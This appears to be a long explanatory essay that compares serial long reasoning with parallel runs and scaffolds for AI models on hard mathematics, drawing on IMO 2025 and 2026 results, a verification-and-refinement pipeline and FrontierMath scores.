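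The result applies to runs that cannot share what they find. Two hundred workers, one at each station, could solve the puzzle quickly by passing messages. Each worker knows the stations one stop away and asks the workers there about the next stop, and so learns the stations two stops away. Each round of asking doubles the distance, so seven rounds cover 128 stops, more than the whole line. The puzzle is therefore parallel by Liu and colleagues' definition, unlike repeated squaring, which has no known shortcut like this. Theory of this kind is strong evidence against independent sampling but much weaker evidence against a team such as OpenAI's 10,000 agents, which exchanged millions of messages.

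In a harder version, the route repeatedly forks into short branches, long branches and dead ends. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small transformers on such graphs. On the deepest graphs, a model that had learned to write out only the shortest route never produced a valid route, while one that had learned to explore and backtrack found a route every time. Choosing directions at random gives one chance in 768 of following the shortest route, so an even chance of finding it at least once takes about 530 independent attempts. Each extra fork multiplies that number by four.

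They saw the same pattern in three language models with 32 billion parameters each, including a version of DeepSeek-R1. The models needed roughly a thousand tokens to do noticeably better than guessing, and voting among shorter runs could not make up for the missing length. Once the runs were long enough, adding more of them took less computing than lengthening them for the same improvement.

That last finding fits Gowers's measure of difficulty, in which copies of a model can search for the right hint in parallel, but each needs enough time to finish the proof from it. By that measure, it would be best to use many runs, each just long enough to finish a proof from the right hint. But nobody knows that length in advance for an open problem, and if the runs are too short, all the computing is wasted.

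### Longer chains that do worse

Several experiments from 2025 seem to show that long thinking makes answers less accurate. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares several answers by the same model to the same question. On mathematics benchmarks, the answer with the shortest chain of thought was right an average of 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points more often than a randomly chosen one, depending on the model. Across all the paper's benchmarks, the answer with the longest chain was right 5.4 to 18.8 points less often than a random one.

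*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) examines proofs by four reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. It finds no clear link between reasoning length and accuracy across areas of mathematics, and longer reasoning often came with lower accuracy. It suggests that the models' knowledge varies by area and that errors build up as the reasoning proceeds.

Neither result shows that cutting a chain short would have helped. A model stops early when it finds a solution quickly and keeps going when it hasn't found one, so long chains fail more often even if every extra minute improves the odds. The findings do support preferring answers from shorter chains when choosing among finished attempts.

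A better test changes the length deliberately, as in budget forcing, a method described in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026). When a model is about to end its reasoning, the program blocks the end marker and adds the word "Wait", which often leads it to recheck its work. Forcing the model to continue two, four or six times raised accuracy, though the gains did not continue indefinitely.

Training seems to determine how long that period lasts. Mirtaheri and colleagues took a small model that produced a valid route on 21% of their medium-sized graphs and trained it further on its own successful attempts. After four rounds it succeeded on 92%, and its chains had grown longer because some of those successful attempts included wrong turns from which it had recovered. OpenAI's models from o1 onwards also reasoned for longer as their training increased.

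### Experiments with equal budgets

Three studies from 2026 come closer to answering the question because they give long runs and many short ones the same computing allowance. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues at ByteDance, 2026) tested a 36-billion-parameter model on 456 hard programming problems. In the serial arrangement, the model wrote a solution, then checked and revised it for up to 16 rounds. In the parallel arrangement, it wrote up to 16 separate solutions and checked each one to choose among them.

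McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the newest from March 2026, for *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The tasks included 12 problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics whose answers a program can check, and 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. From these runs they calculated what the same total computing would have achieved if split among two, five or ten runs. The third study, by Yang and colleagues, compared three answers and a judge with one answer that the model criticised and then revised.

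| Study | Model and problems | Serial | Parallel | Allowance for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 36-billion-parameter model, 456 programming problems | 49% | 45% | 160,000 tokens |
| McFadyen and colleagues | Six frontier models, 12 FrontierMath problems | 62.5% | 65.3% (ten runs) | 10 million tokens |
| McFadyen and colleagues | The same models, 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% (ten runs) | 5 million tokens |
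| Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 60 competition problems | 80% | 87% | At most 524,288 tokens |

On the face of it, parallel runs win three of the four comparisons. The margins mean less than they seem to.

On FrontierMath the average difference is a third of one problem, but the results differed between older and newer models. The three newest, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all did worse with ten runs than with one. For all six models together, ten runs did better only when the total reached nine or ten million tokens, or about a million per run. With smaller totals, one run did better.

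McFadyen and colleagues also scored the parallel runs by pass@k. This inflates parallel scores most where a model can guess, which may explain part of the large gap on Humanity's Last Exam. Their token count also put long runs at a disadvantage, because it included what a model read as well as what it wrote, and a model that works in many steps rereads much of its earlier text at each one. The newest models still did better with a single long run despite both disadvantages, which is probably the best controlled evidence for long thinking on hard mathematics. However, this result comes from 12 problems, and a single run could submit many answers, so even the long runs included some repeated guessing.

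The result from Yang and colleagues has the opposite weakness, because both methods had the same cap but didn't spend the same amount. Three answers and a judge cost $0.176 per problem, while revision cost $0.096, partly because the model could approve its first answer and stop. They tested revision on only two of their five models, and the second of these, Qwen3-Next, scored the same with both methods. The study shows that a second look by the same model adds little on problems of this kind, but not how well revision would have done with equal spending.

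They also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, which answered each problem once, for $0.103, and got 95% right. It beat every arrangement of the cheaper models and cost less than the best arrangement did at full price. Zhang and colleagues found that training also made a difference. Their model levelled off at 33% with chains of about 70,000 tokens, but reached 38% with chains of similar length when they first trained it to judge whether solutions were correct. These results favour the third view, that a better model can be a better use of a budget than a better arrangement.

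In the ByteDance experiment, serial work scored higher than parallel work at every budget until the serial work stopped improving. Its accuracy rose from 34% with a single solution to 55% at about 500,000 tokens, and further rounds of revision did not help. Running 16 of these serial threads in parallel raised accuracy to 61%, but used 7.6 million tokens, about 15 times as many. The threads tried different strategies, whereas another round of revision usually continued with the same one.

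Each new round in the serial arrangement saw only the previous solution and one criticism of it. Anything else the model had worked out was lost, so this was not one continuous chain of thought. The arrangement's advantage came partly from better use of the checker, since a criticism may be enough to fix one solution even if it is too vague to rank eight. In a separate test with eight parallel solutions, at least one was correct on about 54% of problems, but the model picked a correct one on only 48%.

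### Why long runs stall

A larger budget does not help a run that has stopped making progress. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) studied how runs stall, using three methods of repeated work, three models and three sets of problems. In one method, which resembled compaction, the model answered, summarised its answer, and used the summary to answer again. In another, the model criticised and revised its work. The third kept a pool of answers and combined them.

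In all 27 combinations, some runs fell into what Rance and colleagues call an attractor, a small group of similar answers that a run rarely leaves in later rounds. Runs lasted up to 60 rounds, but on average 54% were in an attractor within the first four. An attractor is harmless if its answers are right. But two runs by the same model on the same question sometimes ended in different attractors, one of which contained only wrong answers, so the model could have reached a better answer than it did in that run.

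The British tests show something similar in much stronger models. When nobody told the models whether their answers were right, 94% of the FrontierMath runs ended because the model had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row, and only 6% used all ten million tokens. So when one run of ten million tokens was compared with ten runs of one million, the long run had often stopped well short of its limit. Some of those runs had the right answer, but the others had settled on a wrong one with most of their tokens unused.

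A stalled serial run can escape by starting again, which explains why parallel runs help at that point. Rance and colleagues instead switched between two different models during the run. An answer that one model kept returning to was less likely to trap the other, and the share of runs stuck in such attractors fell by 21 percentage points. Switching also produced a correct answer at some point in the run on 3.3 percentage points more of the problems than independent sampling did with the same amount of computing. They say there was previously little evidence that repeated refinement by ready-made models could reach answers that independent sampling could not.

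This is relevant to the unit distance problem, where the model dropped the central idea and returned to it some 40 pages later. Avoiding an attractor for that long is a separate ability, which the models in the Oxford experiments, with up to 235 billion parameters, mostly lacked. OpenAI's model did it at least once, and the company has not disclosed why it could.

### An experiment that would settle it

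The evidence comes mainly from tests of small models on problems with short answers. Programming contests and numerical questions take a good solver minutes or hours, and the leading developers already had better models than those tested. Newer models tended to gain less from dividing the budget on all five of the benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues analysed in this way, which suggests a trend. But six models are too few to show that it holds for GPT-6 Astra or its successors, and none of these studies tested models on research-level proofs.

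A decisive test would take one frontier model and perhaps a hundred research problems with unpublished proofs. Each problem would get ten million output tokens in each of four arrangements: one run, ten separate runs, a hundred separate runs, and ten runs that could read one another's notes. Each arrangement would submit a single proof, chosen without outside help, and experts would grade it without knowing which arrangement produced it. The researchers would also report how often each arrangement found a correct proof but did not submit it. If one run beat ten separate ones but not the ten that shared notes, its advantage would come from building on earlier work, not from doing so within a single run. At GPT-6 Astra's public price, the test would cost about $200,000 in tokens, far less than OpenAI spent on the Navier–Stokes problem.

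OpenAI could answer a narrower version of the question for much less money. Rybin estimates that the reasoning behind the unit distance disproof came to at most one or two million tokens, or $100 at the highest price he knows of. If that is the size of the largest budget on the chart, a hundred runs of half the length would cost no more than $5,000. That would be enough runs to measure their success rate to within about ten percentage points. If the rate is above 29%, the shorter runs are the better use of the same computing.

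## The 2025 Olympiad: the same score from differently built systems

No developer has published a test like that, but the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was the closest thing to a natural experiment. Systems with different designs attempted the same six new problems, and the entries from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored 35 out of 42. The tie is weak evidence that an elaborate scaffold adds little over a single model reasoning for a long time, because it is doubtful that either entry was that simple or that the problems could separate a better system from a slightly worse one.

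### The contest and its graders

Contestants have 4.5 hours for three problems in each session, an average of 90 minutes per problem. Each problem is worth seven points and asks for a full proof. A correct answer without a proof earns at most one point, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. In 2025 a gold medal took 35 points, equal to five perfect solutions. Of the 630 students who competed on Australia's Sunshine Coast, 26 scored above 35 and five got full marks, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025).

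The graders are called coordinators. Evan Chen, who was one of them, explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025) that before the exam the organisers agree on a marking scheme for each problem, which sets out how many points partial progress is worth. Coordinators then settle each mark with the leaders of the student's team.

The AI entries did not all go through this process. OpenAI hired three former Olympiad medallists, who each graded every proof and had to agree. Google DeepMind had coordinators grade its proofs by the same criteria as the students', according to Luong and Lockhart. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, confirmed Google DeepMind's 35 points. But according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, he said the organisation could not validate the methods behind AI results, including how much computing the companies used and whether people had helped.

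Some graders objected to the word "official". *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by one of them, calls such claims "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a few coordinators is not the same as grading through channels that everyone in charge has endorsed. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to evaluate proofs on the spot. These complaints about procedure are fair, but the proofs seem sound. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) says that both companies' systems solved the five problems with no logical gaps.

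The timing of OpenAI's announcement also caused a dispute, because it came within an hour of the students receiving their medals. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said his company had waited because the Olympiad's board had asked all laboratories to let experts verify the results and students enjoy their acclaim first. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that a board member had asked the company only to wait until after the award ceremony, which it did.

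### OpenAI's entry

OpenAI entered an experimental reasoning model. It received the official problem statements, worked for two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved problems 1 to 5 and gave no answer to problem 6. OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said the model had received "very little IMO-specific work" (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, 2025). His colleague Sébastien Bubeck called it "a next-word prediction machine" with "no tools no nothing" in a post (quoted in Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, 2025).

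When Sequoia Capital's interviewer asked about multi-agent systems, Brown said that besides thinking for a very long time, the work had "involved scaling up parallel compute" and had "a multi-agent component", but he declined to go into the techniques. So the system had no calculator or proof checker, but it involved more than one model writing one long chain of thought. OpenAI has not disclosed how many agents ran, whether they read one another's work, or how the system arrived at the proof it submitted.

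Longer thinking seems to have helped too. Sheryl Hsu, who worked on the entry with Brown and Alexander Wei, told Scientific American that towards the end they increased the thinking time from minutes to hours and saw surprising gains on their internal test set. Those results could be strong evidence that long thinking is the main reason for the systems' success, but OpenAI has not published them. Hsu was also describing a general increase in test-time compute, which in this project included the parallel agents, so the gains may not have come from longer thinking alone.

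The team watched the model's chain of thought as it came in. Brown could not follow the mathematics, but he could tell how the model was doing because it wrote "good" a lot when it was confident and used many question marks when it wasn't. On problem 6, it kept writing that the problem seemed hard and that it had made no progress. Hsu says the team "threw a lot of compute" at the problem, and the model eventually returned "No answer".

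Wei regards this restraint as an early sign that the training was working. It also helps a multi-agent system choose among its agents' proofs. Brown adds that mathematicians who used earlier reasoning models complained mainly about convincing wrong answers, which took a long time to check.

### Google DeepMind's entry

Google DeepMind was more open about Deep Think's parallel lines of thought. For the Olympiad, it also trained a version of the model with new reinforcement learning techniques on data that included theorem proving. It gave this version a curated collection of good solutions to maths problems and added general hints about Olympiad problems to its instructions. Like OpenAI's model, Deep Think read the official statements, used no tools and finished within the time limit.

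Deep Think seems not to have needed the solutions and hints for these five problems, though they look like a real advantage over OpenAI's entry. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* includes a later statement from Vinay Ramasesh, a researcher at Google DeepMind, that a Deep Think system without access to Olympiad problems or special instructions could get the same score. This was an informal ablation, a test that removes part of a system to see whether it still works. Nobody has reported the more useful ablation, in which Deep Think would follow a single line of thought for the same 4.5 hours. Google DeepMind also has not disclosed how many lines of thought ran in parallel or how much computing they used.

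The two entries had more in common than their announcements suggested. Both ran for hours, used parallel computing, and relied on new reinforcement learning for proofs. Neither company entered a system that used a single chain of thought, so the tie can't show that one chain performs as well as several working together.

Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, objects that models often write several solutions and submit the one they grade highest. In Scientific American, she compares this to letting several students work independently and handing in only the best solution. This is a good objection to comparing the systems with individual students, but it is a weaker explanation of the gold-medal scores, because models already on sale had been given the same advantage and still did badly.

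### The same model with a checking loop

MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests before the problems can enter their training data, ran several public models on the 2025 Olympiad. For each submission, a model wrote 32 solutions and then judged them against one another in a knockout tournament. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with about 13 points, below the 19 needed for a bronze medal. GPT-5, released after the contest, later scored 16. *MathArena* (2025) contrasts these results with other contests, where the best models outperformed the top 1% of human participants.

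Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, took three of the same models and changed only the scaffold:

1. The model writes a solution. Its instructions put rigour ahead of reaching an answer and tell it to admit when a solution is incomplete.
2. The model reviews its draft and tries to improve it.
3. A verifier, which is the same model with a different prompt, goes through the solution step by step and lists the problems. It distinguishes critical errors, which break the argument, from gaps in the justification.
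4. An optional review removes mistaken complaints from the list.
5. The model corrects the solution, which then goes back to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a solution that passes five checks, and rejects one that keeps showing serious problems.

| Model | Best of 32, as tested by MathArena | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 points | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| Grok-4 | 9 points | 5 of 6 problems solved |
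| GPT-5 | 16 points | 5 of 6 problems solved |

Five full solutions are worth 35 points, so each model went from below bronze to the gold threshold with no further training. The gain could come from checking, but also from longer thinking, which the pipeline allowed. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per answer, or about 11 minutes' worth at 50 tokens a second. Huang and Yang noticed that it almost always used up this allowance on the first draft, and they consider it too little for a typical Olympiad problem. Every later step has a new allowance. A solution that is corrected five times goes through a draft, an improvement, six checks and five rewrites, each building on the one before. Together these steps can use up to 426,000 tokens, 13 times the limit for a single answer.

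The best-of-32 method could use over a million tokens on its 32 solutions, but none of the solutions could build on another. The comparison suggests that depth and checking together work better than generating many solutions and selecting one, but it doesn't show how much depth and checking each contribute. It also doesn't control for total computing, because Huang and Yang repeated the whole procedure "some number of times" for each problem, and a rejected run uses as much computing as a successful one.

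Huang and Yang's result also calls for caution because they worked after the contest and, as Epoch AI notes, nobody had independently verified it. Huang and Yang describe the verifier as quite reliable but give no figures, and its five final checks may all miss the same error. In the first version of the experiment, they also gave Gemini hints for two of the five problems it solved, suggesting induction for problem 1 and analytic geometry for problem 2.

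Huang and Yang later solved both problems without hints, using more compute. They argue that the hints only narrowed the search. That is plausible, but narrowing the search can help a great deal, as it did on problem 1.

A later test by MathArena avoids most of these objections. MathArena ran the published pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after Huang and Yang had released their code. The model alone scored 57.7% and the pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed them 92nd and third among 434 human participants. A good scaffold made a large difference to the models of 2025, at least when the length of each answer was tightly limited.

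### Sunny lines

Problem 1 uses a triangle of points (a, b), where a and b are positive whole numbers and a + b is at most n + 1. For n = 3 there are six points, in rows of three, two and one. Exactly n different straight lines must together cover all the points. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any of the triangle's three sides, and the task is to find how many of the n lines can be sunny. The possible numbers are 0, 1 and 3 for every n from 3 upwards.

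The key step is to show that when n is 4 or more, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. There are 3n − 3 points around the edge. A line that doesn't run along a side crosses the edge at most twice, so n such lines cover at most 2n of these points. For n = 4 that is eight of the nine points, and the shortfall grows with n. So at least one line runs along a side, and it isn't sunny. Removing that line and its points leaves a triangle one size smaller, with one line fewer and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this reduces every larger case to n = 3.

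The case n = 3 is small enough to check by hand:

- The lines x = 1, x = 2 and x = 3 cover all six points, and none is sunny.
- The lines x = 1, y = 1 and y = x work, and one is sunny.
- The lines y = x, x + 2y = 5 and 2x + y = 5 work, and all three are sunny.

Exactly two sunny lines are impossible. A sunny line covers at most two of the six points, so the remaining line has to cover at least two. If it covers three, it runs along a side and leaves a small triangle of three points. One of the sunny lines would have to go through two of these, but any line through two of them is parallel to a side. If the remaining line covers exactly two points, it leaves four, three of which lie along one side. Each sunny line would have to cover two of the four, so one of them would have to run along that side. Each step back to a larger triangle adds a line along a side, which leaves the number of sunny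 lines unchanged.

People find this the easiest of the six problems, but no public model solved it in MathArena's test. The gold-medal systems solved it, but Epoch AI found that they needed paragraphs of algebra for a reduction that a person can explain in one sentence. Epoch attributes this to language models' difficulty in picturing a triangle that loses a side and remains a triangle, which means they need more thinking time to find a symbolic argument instead. If that is right, long thinking partly made up for a lack of intuition.

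This makes the hint to use induction look more valuable. Induction means proving a statement for one size by relying on a smaller size, which is the key step above. The hint points the solver toward shrinking the triangle, though it doesn't explain why a line must run along a side. By Gowers's measure, if the model would otherwise have tried induction one time in eight, the hint was worth three bits and saved seven-eighths of the runs. Huang and Yang don't report how much more computation the hint-free solution needed, which would have given a rough value for the hint.

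### Why problem 6 defeated the systems

Problem 6 asks for the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025-by-2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The minimum is 2,112. The natural first idea, leaving the squares on a diagonal uncovered, takes 4,048 tiles, because the regions on either side are staircases that need 2,024 each.

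On a four-by-four grid, leaving the diagonal uncovered requires six tiles, but another arrangement requires only five. It leaves uncovered the second square of the top row, the fourth square of the second row, the first square of the third row and the third square of the bottom row. A two-by-two tile covers the middle, and four tiles of two squares each fit around it like the blades of a windmill.

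Huang and Yang's pipeline, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, got the answer 4,048 and tried to prove that nothing smaller was possible. The proof assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left or right of the uncovered squares in its rows. The middle tile of the windmill breaks this assumption because it lies to the left of the uncovered square in the second row and to the right of the one in the third. More rounds of checking and correction could not have fixed the proof, because a smaller number is possible, and the model first needed a different idea about how to arrange the tiles.

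A solver has to find the clever arrangement for the large grid and then prove that no other choice of uncovered squares allows fewer tiles. Wei told Sequoia Capital that he doubted he could solve the problem even with months to think and a big hint about the main idea. He said that models did better on problems with many small steps than on combinatorics problems, which often call for a leap of insight. Only six of the 630 students solved it completely, and 55 others earned partial credit, according to Willison's post on the Gemini result.

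OpenAI used a lot of test-time compute of some kind on this problem and still didn't solve it, which is evidence against simple versions of both the long-thinking view and the parallel-search view. But the company has not disclosed how much compute it used, and the attempt had to fit within 4.5 hours.

### Why the scores tied

Chen, who coaches the US team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems. Epoch AI uses his ratings to argue that the 2025 contest was unusually bad at measuring AI systems:

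| Problem | Area | Difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 |

None of the 2025 problems was rated between 25 and 50, so a system that can reliably solve problems rated 25 would score 35, and so would one that can reliably solve problems rated 45. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40 when it earned the silver medal in 2024, so the 2025 contest couldn't even show whether the new systems had caught up with it. Ramasesh's ablation has the same weakness, because Deep Think might have lost a good deal of ability without its hints and example solutions and still have scored 35.

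Harmonic, a start-up whose system writes proofs in Lean, solved the same five problems with a much stricter checker. Riehl reports that the formal systems needed the problems in a special format and took days. ByteDance's formal system solved four. At least one system of each type, whether it used parallel thinking, repeated checks by the same model or a formal proof checker, solved the five easier problems and missed the sixth. The simplest explanation is that any well-equipped system that year could solve those five, while the sixth was far beyond all of them.

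Both companies' systems solved five problems with one submission each, which suggests high reliability, because a system that gets each proof right 87% of the time has only an even chance of getting five right. Earlier models had often come close. On the two problems rated 15, MathArena judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs fell short mainly because of relatively minor logical errors. Careful checking and training on proofs are both well suited to removing such errors, and a single long run could also remove them if it included enough rereading.

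The test of Gemini 2.5 Pro is better evidence of what the scaffold contributes than the tie between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because the model stayed the same while the score rose from 13 points to the equivalent of 35. The two companies changed the model, the training, the thinking time and the parallel computing all at once.

### Perfect scores in 2026

The 2026 Olympiad took place in Shanghai in July. Two Chinese systems, Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0 from the social media company Xiaohongshu, scored 42 out of 42. Seven of the 666 students did the same, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, and the gold threshold was 29. The organisers had stricter procedures for AI this time. Companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a set time, and the organisers graded them. Asharq Al-Awsat's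 *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) reports that people could not give hints, edit answers or choose among several solutions. A system could still choose among its own attempts.

Both systems appear to have had substantial scaffolds. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) reports that Xiaohongshu achieved its perfect score with a special branch of its model, run inside an internal program that generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. Less is known about Celia. *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score*, a brief web summary, calls it an agent system based on Huawei's openPangu 2.0 Pro model. Neither company has disclosed how much computing it used or how many attempts its system made.

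A test by Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, produced four more perfect scores, from systems built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that AI agents based on Claude, not the Olympiad's organisers, graded the solutions.

The most useful result for judging scaffolds comes from Anthropic, which reports testing its model Claude Opus 5 on each problem with no tools, no scaffold and an output limit of 256,000 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, that is about 85 minutes of writing, close to the 90 minutes a student has for each problem. The model wrote four independent solutions to each of the six problems, and a panel of three AI models judged all 24 correct. Human experts graded the first solution to each problem, a selection Anthropic had made in advance, and gave all six full marks.

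This avoids Riehl's objection, because nobody selected the best of several attempts. If each attempt had only an 80% chance of success, all 24 would succeed in about one test out of 200. The grading is less independent than in the official results, since two of the three AI judges were Anthropic's own models and experts read only a quarter of the proofs. Even if the panel missed a few errors, a model without a scaffold could by then do what had required parallel agents or a checking loop a year earlier, and could also solve the new contest's hardest problem.

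Cheaper models also reached gold, though they relied more on repeated attempts. Cline, which makes a coding agent, tested eight models on the 2026 problems and counted the best of several attempts. Its *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026) reports that an inexpensive open-weight model scored 30, one point above the gold threshold. Cline warns that small changes to the prompt or the number of retries can affect such scores.

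On Olympiad problems, a scaffold greatly helped the public models of 2025, but a leading model of 2026 didn't need one. Opus 5's result doesn't show whether training or longer thinking replaced the scaffold, because the model had both. Its limit of 256,000 tokens was nearly eight times the thinking allowance that Gemini 2.5 Pro used up on its first drafts. Running Opus 5 with Gemini's old limit would help to separate the two explanations, but Anthropic reports only one limit, with the effort setting at its maximum for all but one of the 24 solutions. In that case, the model ran out of tokens before finishing, then solved the problem when Anthropic tried again with a lower effort setting.

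## What the FrontierMath benchmarks show about thinking time and tools

In November 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, raised the token limit tenfold on FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics. It did so because models were hitting the old limit more and more often. The problems and tools stayed the same, so any gain would have come from having more room to think and calculate. Epoch AI then reran several of the strongest recent models, but *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the page that records the change, doesn't give their scores under the old limit.

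Other FrontierMath results can still rule out some explanations. Epoch AI fixes the problems in advance, so nobody can report only the successes. In its standard tests, every model gets the same tools and no human help. If one model outscores another, the reason must be its training, the length of its reasoning, or some hidden process the developer runs, such as parallel copies of the model.

### The test and its limits

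Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the current version has 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 harder ones in Tier 4. Twelve of the problems are public samples, and scores come from the rest.

To answer a FrontierMath problem, a model submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. A program checks the answer, and the model doesn't have to prove it. While working, the model can write and run Python programs, each for up to 30 seconds.

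In a standard FrontierMath run, the model has to submit an answer once it reaches 660,000 tokens, and the run ends at one million. Tokens the model reads count as well as tokens it writes. At 50 tokens a second, a model that used no tools could think for about 3.7 hours before having to answer. If every Python call makes the model reread the whole conversation, a model that writes 10,000 tokens between calls reaches 660,000 after 11 steps, having written only 110,000 tokens in about 37 minutes. Before November 2025, a run was limited to 100,000 tokens, which allowed at most 33 minutes of writing at the same speed, so the standard test could not show whether hours of thinking improved results.

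OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to much of it. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 non-public problems in Tiers 1 to 3 of the first version and solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 non-public problems in Tier 4, with their solutions. If OpenAI had trained its models on this material, they should do worse on the problems whose solutions it lacked. In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro did slightly worse on those problems, scoring 42% compared with 52% on the others. In Tier 4 it did better on them, scoring 55% compared with 25%. Neither difference is statistically significant, so there is no clear sign of an unfair advantage.

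### From under 2% to 98%

When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, the leading models solved under 2% of the problems. The table shows some later scores, all measured by Epoch AI except the last, which OpenAI published. The scores for Deep Think come from Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, and those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

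| Model | Version of the benchmark | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 | 29% | 10% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 1 | – | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 38% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 1 | – | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 50% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | – | About 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 87% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | – | 97.6% |

The very large apparent jump from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.5 between March and June 2026 came partly from corrections to the benchmark. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems, and in June it released a second version that corrected 135 of the original 350 and dropped 12. According to Digital Applied (2026), scores rose across models while their ranking stayed much the same.

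The errors also affect an earlier finding about repeated attempts. For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 at medium effort 32 times, and the share of problems solved at least once seemed to level off below 50%. All the models Epoch AI had tested had together solved 57%, and it guessed that even running all of them repeatedly would solve less than 70%. But a correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong, however many times a model tries, so the errors probably caused part of this ceiling. On the corrected problems, Fable 5 scored 87% in Tiers 1 to 3.

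Tier 4 is now saturated. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 non-public problems, which leaves almost no room to measure a better model or scaffold. OpenAI's access to Tier 4 problems can't explain such a score. Epoch AI had withheld 20 of them from the company, and the revision removed seven problems from the tier, so at least 13 of the 20 should remain. Since GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem, it must have solved at least 12 that OpenAI had not seen, unless OpenAI has since gained access to more.

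### The same model in different set-ups

The widest gap between two tests of one model came early in 2025, when OpenAI reported that its small reasoning model o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath and Epoch AI measured 11%. Epoch AI suggests the results may differ because OpenAI used a more powerful scaffold, because it used more test-time compute, or because OpenAI's 180 problems were easier than Epoch AI's 290.

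If the 180 problems were all among the 290, the choice of problems can't explain the whole gap. Epoch AI's 11% amounts to about 32 problems. Even if all 32 had been in OpenAI's set, the score on that set would have been 18%. The remaining 14 points of the gap are too large a difference to be luck, so most of them probably came from the scaffold or the extra compute. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about its test to determine which.

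Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one done by hand in ChatGPT with web search and code, and the other in Epoch AI's usual scaffold. Each run solved six of the 48 problems (13%). Together they solved eight (17%), including four that both runs solved.

Each run solved six problems, four of which were the same. This overlap suggests that about 6 × 6 / 4 = 9 problems were within GPT-5 Pro's reach and that each run solved two-thirds of them. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, from the number of marked fish in a second catch. The true number of problems is probably higher, because two runs will miss most of those that the model solves only occasionally. Still, a few more runs would mostly have solved the same problems again.

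OpenAI's Pro models use more computing per question than the standard ones. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems (31%), compared with 17% for GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" effort setting. The set-ups may have differed, because Epoch AI ran the Pro model manually on the ChatGPT website after technical problems with its own scaffold. GPT-5 Pro's equal scores suggest that the set-up matters less than the extra computing.

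GPT-5.4 allowed a cleaner comparison. The Pro model solved 38% of Tier 4, or 18 problems, in one run. The standard model at xhigh effort also solved 18, but over ten runs (pass@10). Both models must have solved the same 16 or 17 problems, because the standard model solved at least one that Pro missed, and all models in all runs had solved only 20 different problems by then.

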